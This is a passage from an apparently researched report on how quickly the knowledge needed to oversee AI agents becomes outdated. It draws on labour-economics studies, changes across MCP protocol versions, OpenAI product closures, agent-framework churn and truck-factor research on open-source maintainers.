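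The pay data show a milder version of the same flattening. In American Community Survey data from 2009 to 2017, Deming and Noray found that computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than a reference group of other graduates early in their careers, but 33% more by age 50. The premium for business graduates fell from about 38% to 20%. Social scientists and natural scientists gained on the reference group as they aged, partly because many natural scientists go on to graduate school. Pay rose with age in every field, but graduates in most other subjects never fully caught up with engineers' pay.

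They also ranked degrees by how fast skills were changing in the jobs recent graduates held. Graduates with a degree one standard deviation higher on this scale, roughly the gap between computer science and history, earned 30% more at age 24 and 20% more at 50. When they left out education graduates, many of whom teach on fixed pay scales, the premium fell much further, from 52% to 16%.

If the premium for computer science and engineering kept falling at the same rate, it would take nearly 60 years to halve. Even the steepest of these declines, from 52% to 16%, implies a half-life of about 15 years, much longer than two and a half. But as with Rosen's earnings data, the workers were relearning all along, so the slow decline doesn't show that the skills themselves lasted.

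The decline was tied to technical jobs rather than technical degrees. People with other degrees who worked in computing and engineering started with a premium near 40%, which dropped to 20% within a decade. Computer science and engineering graduates who worked elsewhere saw their advantage grow with age. A technical degree may teach things that stay useful even as knowledge of current tools becomes outdated. Deming and Noray caution that graduates in these subjects may also differ in ability or hold different kinds of jobs.

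The share of computer science and engineering graduates working in computing or engineering jobs fell from 59% at age 26 to 41% at age 50. Almost all of this decline came from moves into management outside technical fields. The model predicts that fast learners are especially likely to leave these jobs, because they depend less on what they learned at university and what they learn later accumulates better in jobs that change slowly. In surveys that followed people to age 34, those who scored one standard deviation above average on a cognitive test were 4.9 percentage points more likely than average to work in STEM at 23, but only 1.6 points more likely at 34.

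If overseers behave the same way, some of the people best able to learn a new log format will have moved to other jobs by the time the third or fourth one is introduced. They may still be responsible for agents as managers, but with less daily practice in reading what the agents do.

The comparison by age has a weakness. The American Community Survey questions different people each year, so its 50-year-olds studied computing in the 1980s or so, and they may earn less relative to younger workers for reasons other than obsolescence. Deming and Noray acknowledge that career ladders and training opportunities also differ between occupations. Their strongest counter-evidence is historical. Using newspaper job adverts collected by other researchers, they found that the rate of skill change in STEM jobs more than doubled between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, as computers spread, and slowed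 again in the 1990s. The pay premium for STEM workers aged 23 to 26 over older colleagues followed the same path. It rose from close to zero in the mid-1970s to 24% in the mid-1980s and fell to 8% by the late 1990s, a pattern that a fixed career ladder would not produce.

### The death of Flash

Averages over whole occupations obscure what happens to people who know one tool well. In April 2010 Steve Jobs announced that Apple's phones and tablets would not support Adobe Flash, then a popular set of tools for building games, adverts and other interactive web content. *The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020) tracks the effects in a large online freelance market, using data on each person's hours, pay and applications. By 2015 Flash openings had fallen by more than 80% relative to openings for PHP, a programming language that stayed in use.

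Assuming a constant rate of decline, that is a half-life of a little over two years. This is close to Smerdon's figure for software, but it describes demand for a single product that became famous for falling out of use, so it is weak evidence about a typical tool.

Hourly pay for Flash work hardly changed. Horton and Tambe matched 1,397 freelancers who had worked in Flash with 1,342 similar ones who had not, and estimated that Flash's decline had almost exactly zero effect on average wages. Hours fell by about 10% for freelancers with Flash experience, and by about 20% for those who had worked only in Flash. The number of applicants per opening stayed roughly the same, although it would be expected to rise if thousands of openings had disappeared.

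The explanation is that developers left Flash as quickly as the work disappeared. Flash jobs had been attractive partly for the experience they gave. Once that experience was worth little, newcomers stayed away and many existing developers moved on, some while Flash openings were still plentiful. When Horton and Tambe surveyed 186 former Flash developers, most of the retraining they described was on paid projects in the new skill, sometimes at a reduced rate. Books and courses mattered much less.

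Time spent on Flash raised a developer's pay in other work by an estimated two-thirds as much as the same amount of time spent on non-Flash work. Developers who already knew HTML5, widely seen as the successor to Flash, gained hours of work. The third of developers who had been out of school longest had large losses in both wages and hours, while the third who had left school most recently lost nothing and may have gained.

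Horton and Tambe point out that this was an easy setting to adjust in, because projects were short, hiring was low-stakes and there were many related skills to move to. An overseer may find it harder to learn a new permission system by practising on paid work, since a beginner's mistake could let a dangerous action through.

### New machines and newly trained rivals

German metalworkers had a harder time. Until the late 1980s, apprentices training to make precision metal parts learned to drill, turn or mill on manual machines. Computer numerical control (CNC) machines combined these processes and ran them from a program. A 1987 reform required every new apprentice in the occupation to learn CNC, and the first of them graduated in 1991. *The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change* (Janssen and Mohrenweiser, 2018) uses social security records to examine what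 happened to workers who had qualified just too early to be covered by the reform.

One study followed about 9,000 machining workers who graduated between 1984 and 1989, and compared them with about 10,800 mechanics who had trained in the same firms but assembled parts and did not use computer numerical control (CNC). The two groups earned almost the same until 1991. Afterwards the machining workers' daily pay fell about 3% behind, and the gap never closed. By 2010 their total loss was about 70% of a year's earnings. Their risk of being unemployed at some point in a year rose by two percentage points at most. Many changed occupation, sometimes within the same firm, and those who stayed appear to have missed promotions.

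These workers were in their twenties, with decades of work ahead of them, so it is surprising that they didn't retrain. The new curriculum required at least eight weeks of CNC programming and at least 26 weeks of work on non-manual machines, which gives an idea of the cost. A worker who had to give up eight weeks' pay to avoid losing 70% of a year's pay would have been much better off. If he had to give up pay for all 34 weeks, or about 65% of a year, he would have gained almost nothing, especially as the losses were spread over two decades. Janssen and Mohrenweiser suggest that retraining cost too much or that workers could not finance it, while firms found it cheaper to hire new graduates.

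A larger study suggests that age matters more than the CNC case implies. *Expertise at Work* (Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage, 2025) examined 365 updates to German training curricula. New entrants who trained under an updated curriculum earned 3.3% more than those who trained under the old one, and 5.5% more where the update involved a lot of technology. Existing workers aged 55 to 65 lost up to 9.7% of their earnings when the new entrants arrived. Younger existing workers kept their pay but changed occupation more often.

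Changing curricula would be a slow way to keep agent overseers' skills current. Salomons and colleagues put the chance that an occupation's curriculum changes in a given year at 3.8%, or about once every 26 years. An update takes around a year and a half to become law and the training typically lasts three years, so the first graduates arrive about four and a half years after someone requests the change. In that time, MCP's maintainers would publish six more revisions of the protocol if they kept to the eight-month gap between the last two.

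*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) measured US workers' exposure to new technology by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks, then linked the result to earnings records. Technology that replaces labour reduced the earnings of exposed workers of all ages, in both office and manual jobs. Technology that makes labour more productive had mixed effects. The researchers argue that even a helpful tool can displace people who lack the skills to use it. An earlier version, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (2021), found losses among both the lowest-paid and the highest-paid workers. The researchers attributed the losses of the lowest-paid to automation of their tasks, and the slower earnings growth of the highest-paid to their skills becoming obsolete.

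### Pay and competence

A fall in pay may reflect competition from newcomers, even when nobody's ability to do the job has changed. CNC machines had already been spreading for years when the first CNC-trained apprentices started work in 1991. Their arrival didn't reduce the older machinists' skills, but it meant employers could hire someone else who knew how to program the machines. An engineer who finds faults in an agent's logs as well as ever could see her pay stagnate for the same reason.

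With Flash, anyone who watched only hourly rates would have made the opposite error, concluding that the skill was holding its value while demand for it was collapsing. Pay stayed level because the supply of developers shrank too. In a 2025 revision of their paper, Horton and Tambe argue that employers can't escape a shortage of skilled people by sticking with older technology, because workers avoid projects that teach them nothing of future value unless the pay is substantially higher. An auditor who needs someone to interpret records from a discontinued agent framework could run into this problem. The few people who still know the framework may be older and expensive to hire.

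Leaving is often a sensible way for workers to adjust, and in most of these studies it is a large part of why they did not suffer more. A Flash developer who switched to HTML5 protected her income, but a company that still ran Flash had one fewer person to maintain it. Labour economists reasonably count her move as a success, but for oversight it is a success only if someone who understands the old system remains or the company shuts that system down.

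Occupational averages also hide durable knowledge. Horton and Tambe note that official statistics would have put their Flash developers and the comparison group in the same broad categories, such as "software developers", and so would not have shown the episode. A computer occupation can have a high rate of skill change while most of what its members rely on stays the same, particularly if employers don't list what they take for granted. An advert for someone to supervise coding agents might list three frameworks but not an understanding of how links between folders work, which was the knowledge needed in the case of the 48,000-file deletion.

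In panel data on older workers, *Does skill obsolescence increase the risk of employment loss?* found that people reported obsolete skills more often when their jobs required constant learning. Those who reported obsolete skills were no more likely to lose employment, and they trained more. Workers who feel out of date may simply be well placed to notice how much has changed, so overseers of AI agents who don't feel out of date could be the greater concern.

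The pay and advert data in these studies mostly end before AI agents came into wide use. Deming and Noray did capture early growth in demand for AI skills, with the share of STEM adverts asking for machine learning or artificial intelligence rising from 3.9% in 2007 to 20.4% in 2019. Much of the newer research instead estimates how exposed each occupation is to AI and compares this with employment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes such studies, including one from 2025 that uses detailed payroll records. They can show whether a job is growing or shrinking, but not how many of the tools its holders learned last year are still in use. The EvoLLLution's *Faster Technology Cycles Mean Faster Retraining Cycles* reports that the World Economic Forum ranks technology as the main cause of changing skills, with AI and cybersecurity in growing demand,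 but these findings don't show how fast skills are changing.

The rising premium for young STEM workers in the 1980s suggests that employers pay for the newest skills when they need them to produce something. They have less reason to pay for those skills in inspection, where much of the benefit goes to other people, so flat pay in inspection could just mean that few employers were looking for the newest skills there.

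## How fast agent infrastructure changes

Job adverts are not detailed enough to show whether an overseer's knowledge still applies. Developers' release notes are more precise because they date each release and list what changed. But they describe software, so for each change we should also ask what someone inspecting an agent would now have to do differently.

### Five versions of MCP

MCP's maintainers name each version after the date of the last change that broke compatibility with earlier versions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning*. Compatible additions don't get a new date, so each new version may break something that used to work. The July 2026 version was the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

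| Version | Weeks since the previous version | One thing that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | – | First release |
| 2025-03-26 | 20 | Added batching |
| 2025-06-18 | 12 | Removed batching |
| 2025-11-25 | 23 | Added Tasks, an experimental feature for long-running jobs |
| 2026-07-28 | 35 | Removed the handshake and sessions |

The average gap is about five months, and the latest gap is the longest. The dates don't show how large each change was, though. Batching let a client pack several requests into one message. The maintainers removed it one version after adding it, with no deprecation period (Delimarsky, 2026, *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*). The removal didn't affect engineers who had never encountered a batch, but one who had updated her log-reading script to split batches got perhaps twelve weeks' use out of that work. The July 2026 version, by contrast,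 affected everyone who ran or inspected a remote server.

Knowledge of an old version can stay useful after a new release because clients and servers may support several versions at once. Anthropic was still rolling out support for the new version across its own products on 28 July. Each request now includes the version it uses. During the changeover, an inspector may find old and new requests in the same day's traffic, and she has to check a request's version to know where to find the rest of its record.

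### One tool call in two versions

Suppose an agent asks a server to delete a single file. Under the November 2025 version, the client first introduced itself with an `initialize` message, and the server replied with a session identifier. The call then looked roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Session-Id: 51d0-77ac

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_file",
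            "arguments": {"path": "tests/old_results.csv"}}}
```

Under the July 2026 version, there is no introduction, and the same call carries more information:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: delete_file
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"_meta": {
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
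              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
                {"name": "test-cleaner", "version": "3.2"}},
            "name": "delete_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "tests/old_results.csv"}}}
```

(Both are shortened and adapted from a comparison on the Model Context Protocol blog.)

The part of the request that matters most for safety hasn't changed, and anyone who could read the old version can still see which file the new one would delete. The message still follows JSON-RPC, a general convention for calling functions on another machine, and travels over HTTP, which also carries web pages. Authorisation still relies on OAuth, the standard that lets one application use another on a person's behalf without their password. All three are older than MCP and common outside AI, so knowledge of them counts as durable.

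The inspector's new work is mostly in connecting the call to everything around it:

| What the inspector wants to know | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Which application made this call? | Find the handshake that opened the session | Read the name in the call's own `_meta` field |
| Which calls belong together? | Search for the session identifier | Follow a trace identifier, or a handle that the server issued |
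| What did the server log? | Read MCP's log messages | Read OpenTelemetry records, or a local server's error output; MCP's log messages still work but are deprecated |
| Which long jobs are running? | Ask for the list with `tasks/list` | Ask about each job by its handle, because the list is gone |
| Was a resource missing? | Look for error −32002 | Look for error −32602, which also covers other invalid requests |

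OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting logs, traces and measurements from software. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, warns developers that the new version changes how they should think about state, meaning whatever a server has to remember between calls. Before July, a server could tie state to the session without the model seeing it. Now the server can give out a handle, an identifier such as a `basket_id`, in one call, and the model passes it back in later ones. A deletion request might therefore name a handle instead of a folder, and an inspector would have to find the earlier call that created the handle to learn which folder it stands for.

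An engineer could learn everything in the table in an afternoon. The danger, as with an empty log, is that she may not know she needs to. For example, an alert set to watch for error −32002 never goes off. Server operators had far more to do, but they were more likely to notice the changes. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026), published on the day of the release, described the rebuilding that advertising technology firms faced.

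### The tools behind the protocol

The tools that agents reach through MCP would keep changing even if MCP itself never changed again, because whoever runs a server decides what it offers. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways in *MCPEvol-Bench*.

The study first collected published code for 515 servers, with 9,273 versions between them, or 18 each on average. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%, which in this study appears to mean deleted or replaced. MCP was less than 18 months old at the time, so if the tools changed at a steady rate, the half-life of a tool in its original form was under 16 months. That is not far from the one-year half-life in the earlier upkeep example.

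That probably overstates how much anyone had to relearn. The most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools, and a reworded description may not change how a tool behaves. But the sample probably understates the change in another respect. Liu and colleagues found 1,461 servers with a version history but kept only those they could still run, so the sample leaves out the servers that had decayed most.

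Their other measurement tracked 1,869 servers that people could use remotely through Smithery, a hosting platform. Every week for three months they tested whether each one worked. The share of valid servers fell from 72.7% in week 1 to 52.0% in week 12. If servers fail at a constant rate, the loss over those 11 weeks gives

ln(72.7 / 52.0) / 11 ≈ 0.0305 a week

and dividing ln 2 by that rate gives a half-life of about 23 weeks. After a year, only about a fifth of the servers that worked in week 1 would still be working.

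The 23-week half-life describes servers and shouldn't be read as the half-life of an overseer's skill. People who understand a server keep that knowledge when it goes down, and can use it again if the server comes back or another firm runs the same code. Some servers may have gone down because their owners abandoned them, perhaps when they had no users. The calculation gives a hobby project as much weight as a server that thousands of companies depend on. More than a quarter of the servers in the sample had also failed before the calculation starts, and two measurements can't establish that the rate is constant.

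The weekly test can also understate how far an inspector's knowledge has gone out of date, because a server still counts as valid if it passes after its owner has changed every tool on it. One of the two main causes of failure in the study was a "bad request" error, which comes from a server that is running but rejects the message. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to compatibility conflicts. In these cases the way to call the server may have changed, which would make knowledge of the old way obsolete.

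### What changed tools did to the agents

If tools change faster than people can follow, an overseer might rely on an AI model to keep up. Liu and colleagues tested how well models handle such changes. They wrote 201 tasks that required tools from several servers, then had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the servers' code as a developer might, for example by adding a tool or an optional setting. Agents attempted the tasks with the original servers, after three rounds of changes, and after five. Another model scored the results out of ten, and its rankings agreed fairly well with those of three human experts.

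| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

Llama's performance held steady only because it was already failing most of the tasks. The best of the three frontier models declined much less than the other two, so newer models may well decline less than these did. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions did the most harm, while removing tools did little.

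An overseer could easily miss these mistakes. The agents made few additional errors in the form of their calls, but errors of planning and reasoning rose by about a third. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched for trains between the two cities and got them all. After the change, the description of one field included a note that a station code was available from another tool, so the agent looked up the codes and searched between just two stations, missing trains from the others. Because every call succeeded, an overseer could have caught the fault only by knowing what the tool could return, or at least that Beijing has more than one large station.

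These losses don't measure obsolescence as a person would experience it. The agents had no habits to unlearn, because at the start of each run they read the descriptions of the version they were using. They did worse with later versions because those versions were harder to use, or because the researchers had written and checked the tasks on the original servers.

A second test makes the latter explanation more likely. Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on 50 genuine older versions of the servers, and the models did worse than with the current versions, by 12.3% for GPT-5.4 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers take this as confirmation that the problem is real, although the effect runs in the opposite direction, with agents doing better after the developers' real changes than before them. In both tests, agents did best with the version for which the researchers had designed the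 tasks. This is a warning for any firm that tests an agent once and then lets the tools change, but it isn't evidence that tools get harder to use as they develop.

### Version trouble in the frameworks

Frameworks are another source of change. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, gathered 1,575 agent projects from GitHub and 8,710 discussions among their developers. They write in the introduction that version problems affect over 23% of projects, but in the results they report that version problems make up 23.53% of technical obstacles. The second description fits the method better, because they sorted discussions by type of problem. If so, almost a quarter of the problems people raised concerned versions, but the share of projects with such problems is unknown.

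One of the study's examples is AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for getting several agents to work together. Version 0.4 was a redesign that was completely incompatible with version 0.2. The community split and several competing packages appeared, so developers first had to work out which AutoGen a tutorial was about. LangChain, the most widely used framework in the study, had large-scale build failures when it moved to a new version of Pydantic, a library that checks the structure of data.

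Learning materials also lagged behind. Wang and colleagues found that many examples for Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft framework, were out of date. Among the most popular quarter of projects, 96% used two or more agent frameworks or related ones, so an overseer often has to follow several sets of release notes and know which versions work together.

The study has several limitations. GPT-4 summarised the discussions, and people checked 500 of the summaries. The sample contains only open-source projects and ends in July 2025. Wang and colleagues did not compare agents with other software, where version conflicts are also a common complaint, so the 23% is not evidence that agent frameworks are unusually unstable. Much of the trouble was with builds and installations, and a failed build is hard to overlook because it stops a developer from releasing anything.

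### Successors and closures

Developers who had adapted to AutoGen's redesign soon had to migrate again. On 1 October, Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent Framework, which combined AutoGen with Semantic Kernel. Microsoft said customers wanted both AutoGen's inventive ideas and Semantic Kernel's stability. Microsoft (2026) issued a near-final version on 19 February and named it the successor to both older frameworks, including Semantic Kernel, which it had presented as the stable choice. Version 1.0 came out on 3 April, six months after the introduction.

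Some knowledge of AutoGen still applied after the change, because Agent Framework kept AutoGen's patterns for organising agents, such as handing a task from one agent to another or having several talk in a group chat. Microsoft (2026) also supplied assistants that read a team's old code and write a step-by-step plan for moving it. These plans help the people who rewrite the code, but anyone who reads the new framework's records will still have to learn where those records are and what they contain.

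OpenAI's products changed more abruptly because OpenAI hosted them and could switch them off, whereas a team can keep running an old copy of AutoGen at its own risk. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Product | Use to an overseer | Notice | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants API | Reading an agent's messages and the steps of each run | August 2025 | Closed 26 August 2026 |
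| Reusable prompts | Comparing and restoring versions of an agent's instructions | 3 June 2026 | Scheduled for 30 November 2026 |
| Agent Builder | Viewing traces; pausing or stopping an agent | 3 June 2026 | Scheduled for 30 November 2026 |
| Evals | Testing agents and grading their traces | 3 June 2026 | Read-only from 31 October 2026; closure scheduled for 30 November |

The first of these closures is certain, because the Assistants API no longer accepts requests. The evidence for the other three is only that they were scheduled. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) says Agent Builder and Evals would no longer be available from 30 November, and on 1 December *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) still described that closure as scheduled.

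The Assistants API let developers store an agent's instructions and conversations with OpenAI. In its replacement, threads became conversations, runs became responses, and run steps, where an inspector would have looked for tool calls, became items. Instructions moved to reusable prompts, which OpenAI recommended because developers could compare versions and undo changes. Then, on 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that reusable prompts were closing too. For almost three months, customers still on the old service faced one deadline for leaving it and another for leaving the prompts OpenAI had recommended. In OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the instruction to create prompts now comes with a warning that they are also deprecated. In the Agent Builder thread *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer told others to keep such settings in their own code or they would "migrate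 twice".

The closure also left firms without access to their stored records. The request that fetched messages from an old thread no longer works, and the migration guide refers developers to any copies they kept. An auditor investigating an agent's conduct in early 2026 may therefore have no records to read, even with a perfect understanding of the old format. Training can't solve this problem, which comes from missing records rather than outdated expertise.

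Agent Builder, OpenAI's visual tool for assembling agents, was available for the shortest time, less than fourteen months. OpenAI launched it on 6 October 2025, announced its closure 240 days later and set the closure for 180 days after that. According to the AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder*, users could see a trace of an agent's actions and pause or stop it at any time. If it takes a year of daily work to learn to judge how such a product fails, an engineer who started on the first day would have had about eight weeks to use that judgement before the closure.

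### The closure of Evals

Evals matters most for oversight because it was an inspection tool. An eval is a repeatable test in which a developer runs an AI system on a set of cases and scores the results. Neowin's *OpenAI's new AgentKit makes building and deploying AI Agents easier* lists trace grading among the features that OpenAI added in October 2025. Trace grading let a developer automatically assess an agent's whole run instead of just its final answer. A firm could use it to check hundreds of runs for signs that the agent had deleted something without asking. Eight months after adding trace grading, OpenAI announced that Evals would close.

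OpenAI (2026) recommended Promptfoo to those who had to leave. It is an open-source program that developers can run on their own machines, and it has equivalents for test cases, prompts, model choices and scoring criteria. Teams could keep using their knowledge of what to test and what counted as a failure, which probably took the longest to acquire, but they had to relearn how to set up the tests, run them and read the results.

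In *Deprecation notice*, the forum's thread on Evals, a user following OpenAI's instructions for moving could not find the export button they mentioned. Gonzales points to a worse possibility. Many firms run their evals automatically before each release, and if the tests stop running but the release system still reports success, a team may believe long afterward that it is still checking its agent. This could happen even to a team that knows agents very well but missed an announcement.

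Promptfoo is less exposed to a sudden closure because its code is open source and anyone can keep a copy. But in March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying the company behind it. Promptfoo promised to keep maintaining the open-source version and supporting other companies' models. OpenAI's announcement (2026) argued that businesses need clear records of agents' behaviour for oversight and accountability.

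A developer in the forum's thread on reusable prompts, also titled *Deprecation notice*, wrote that these closures followed a pattern, with OpenAI shutting the services it hosted and leaving customers to keep the same information in their own code. The developer added that this means more work at first but leaves OpenAI nothing to deprecate later. This could slow the churn a good deal for an engineer at a customer firm, because her own team decides when its code changes. But it makes an outside auditor's job harder, because firms that used Evals all had the same dashboard, while firms that build their own replacements may each do it differently.

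### Promises of stability

MCP's maintainers have made the most detailed commitment to slow down. Under the policy that Delimarsky drafted, they must wait at least twelve months before removing any feature they deprecate, as with logging, and any replacement must already be available. A public list gives the earliest removal date for each deprecated feature. They can shorten the wait to ninety days if the feature can't be fixed in place and either attackers are exploiting a flaw in it or a security warning has been published.

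The twelve months were a compromise. At a meeting in New York in March 2026, maintainers were reluctant to promise more because agents were developing quickly, and large companies complained that supporting old versions forever was "corrosive tech debt". Delimarsky reasons that a year covers two six-month release cycles, one for the developers of MCP's software kits to adapt and one for everybody else.

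A year is ample time for an overseer who needs two weeks to catch up, if she hears about the change. The policy requires the best-supported software kits to mark deprecated features in their code and recommends that they issue a warning when a program uses one. Those notices are mainly for programmers. A person who only reads the logs might see a warning there, or might not learn of the change until the messages stop.

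The July 2026 version didn't follow this pattern. It removed sessions and the handshake, which had been an ordinary part of the November 2025 version. The maintainers gave notice by outlining the plan in December and finalizing the text in May, ten weeks before release, but old and new did not overlap for a year within the protocol. They argue that such a fundamental change needed a clean break and say they don't intend it to be the norm. The first real test of the policy will be how they handle the features they deprecated in July, including logging, which they can't remove before 28 July 2027 unless a security problem forces them to.

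The policy also covers only the core protocol. It doesn't bind the developers of MCP's software kits or the thousands of people who run servers, so it would not have prevented any of the changes that Liu and colleagues counted.

Microsoft promises stable interfaces, long-term support and compatibility between future releases for version 1.0 of its framework. The promise covers the core, including the feature that pauses a workflow for a person's approval. Several of the parts that an inspector would use most were still previews in April, so Microsoft might change them. They included a debugger that displays an agent's tool calls as they happen and the connection to Microsoft's dashboards for monitoring and evaluation. An engineer who builds agents can therefore rely on version 1.0 sooner than one who inspects them.

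Published notice periods are also useful only if the company keeps to them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster. Its list of upcoming closures shows three months' notice for several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from a notice date of 14 October 2026 to a last day of 14 January 2027. A customer complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum that this was "without required notice". Models are not agent infrastructure in the sense used here, but the same company sets the timetable for both.

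MCP seems to be settling, with longer gaps between versions and a rule against sudden removals. The hosted products and the tools that agents call through the protocol show much less sign of this. An overseer could reasonably learn MCP's message format now and expect that knowledge to last, while treating what she knows about any one server or dashboard as temporary.

### Changes that make inspection easier

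Not all churn hurts oversight. In *MCP Is Growing Up*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, Jones (2026) describes the July version of MCP as easier to run and reason about. The foundation has an interest in MCP's success, but several of the changes support the claim.

Each request now carries the client's name and the protocol version, so an inspector can understand a captured request without the rest of the session. The name can help identify the client but doesn't prove its identity, because the client supplies it. The tool's name also appears in the headers, so a firm's network equipment can record or block every `delete_file` call without opening the message. A server must reject a call whose headers and contents don't match. A server may now ask the user for something only while it is handling a request, so an inspector can trace every approval dialog to an action that the user or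 the agent started.

The standard names for tracing identifiers may help the most, because an engineer can learn them once and use them with any compliant software kit. A trace will still be complete only if every system involved passes the identifiers on. Microsoft also uses OpenTelemetry for monitoring in Agent Framework, so part of what she learns for MCP will be useful there and in software unrelated to AI. In this respect the July revision replaced tool-specific knowledge with durable knowledge, so later changes to MCP should require less relearning.

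OpenAI's Agents API, which was in public beta in autumn 2026, gained a feature in October that makes inspection easier by retrieving the messages and tool calls from a single turn, so that an inspector need not go through a whole session. But the API is also one more interface to learn, and it is unfinished. It organises an agent's work into sessions, and it was introduced to inspectors just after MCP had removed sessions from its own design.

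Whether an improvement is worth learning depends on how often a person will use it. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to learn the new tracing and then saves fifteen minutes each time she reconstructs what an agent did. She recovers the ten hours after forty reconstructions, which takes eight weeks if she does one every working day. An auditor who does one a month would need more than three years, and no version of MCP has yet lasted a year.

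## What happens to knowledge when maintainers leave

Release notes list what changed but seldom explain why the developers chose a particular default or which events the software doesn't log. An engineer who needs to know can ask the developers while they still work on the software. Once they leave, she may not be able to find the answer, even if the software hasn't changed and they still remember the answer.

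Most research on developers leaving software projects covers open-source projects, because their public records show who changed which file and when. Many agent frameworks and MCP servers are open source, so the findings are relevant to them. But the studies measure whether people keep working on a project's code, and an overseer may still be able to inspect an agent for some time after its framework's maintainers leave.

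### The truck factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a software project in serious trouble. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them. A project with a truck factor of one depends on a single person.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues published a widely used way to estimate it in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). Their program reads a project's history and gives each developer an authorship score for each file:

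score = 3.293 + 1.098 × *FA* + 0.164 × *DL* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *AC*)

*FA* is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for everyone else. *DL* is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and *AC* is the number made by other people. The score rises with a developer's own work and gradually falls as others change the file.

Suppose Ana created a file and later changed it five times, Ben changed it ten times and Cara changed it once. Ana scores 4.41, Ben 4.31 and Cara 2.57. The program divides each score by the highest one and, by default, counts a developer as an author if the result is above 0.75 and the original score is at least 3.293. Ben gets 0.98 and Cara 0.58, so the program counts Ana and Ben as authors, but not Cara.

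The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until the remaining authors cover less than half of the files. The number of people removed is the truck factor. Here is a project with ten files:

| Developer | Author of files |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Ben | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Cara | 1, 9 |
| Dev | 10 |

Without Ana, the others still cover seven files. Without Ana and Ben, only files 1, 9 and 10 have an author left, which is 30%, so the truck factor is two. (Removing the biggest author each time is a shortcut, and it doesn't always find the smallest possible group.)

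Now suppose file 10 controls which of an agent's tool calls the software records. If Dev leaves, nine of the project's ten files are still covered and the program reports no danger, but nobody who wrote the logging code remains. The truck factor treats every file as equally important, but some files matter much more to an overseer, who would do better to ask who understands the logging and permission code.

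When the researchers surveyed developers of 67 popular projects, 84% of the valid answers at least partly agreed with the program's list of main authors, but only 53% were at least partly positive about its truck factor estimate. The program seems better at identifying who knows the code than at predicting what would happen if they left.

The truck factor also misses work that leaves no trace in the code. For *Invisible Labor*, Lange, Gibson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 open-source contributors about tasks such as answering forum questions, mentoring and coordinating the team, and concluded that this work helps keep contributors from leaving. Someone who explains to users what a permission setting does may never be counted in a truck factor. In an earlier study of five large industrial projects, Lin and colleagues found that people who mostly wrote documentation left sooner than people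 who wrote code.

AI-written code creates a further problem because the person who submits it may not have read it closely. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) recalculated the truck factors of 24 projects under five scenarios with increasing use of generative AI. Of the 120 results, 86 fell, typically by two developers, and one rose. The median truck factor had been 17, so a drop of two was small for many of these projects. The scenarios are assumptions about how much an author learns from AI-written code, and nobody tested the developers' knowledge.

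### How often projects lose all their core developers

Two large studies used the 2016 program to find projects that had lost all their core developers, meaning everyone counted in the truck factor. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined popular projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) did the same with a much broader sample. Both studies counted a project as recovered if it later gained at least one new core developer.

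| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Popularity required | Among the 500 most-starred in one of six languages | At least 20 stars and 10 contributors |
| Lost all core developers at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Recovered | 128 (41% of those) | 8,849 (27% of those) |
| Had not recovered, as a share of all projects | 10% | 65% |

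Much of the gap must come from differences between the samples. Projects with thousands of users attract people who can take over, and Avelino and colleagues also removed projects labeled as unmaintained in their own descriptions. One person may have written a library with 20 stars for a single job and then stopped needing it.

The definitions of leaving also seem to differ. In the 2019 study, a developer had left if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent change by anyone. Nourry and colleagues describe checking each project once a year and counting a developer as gone after a year without changes. Suppose a lone developer finishes a small tool in March 2022 and nobody changes it again. The first rule never counts her as gone, because the project's last change is her own, so it misses projects that simply stop. The second counts her as gone by March 2023 and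 treats her finished project as abandoned.

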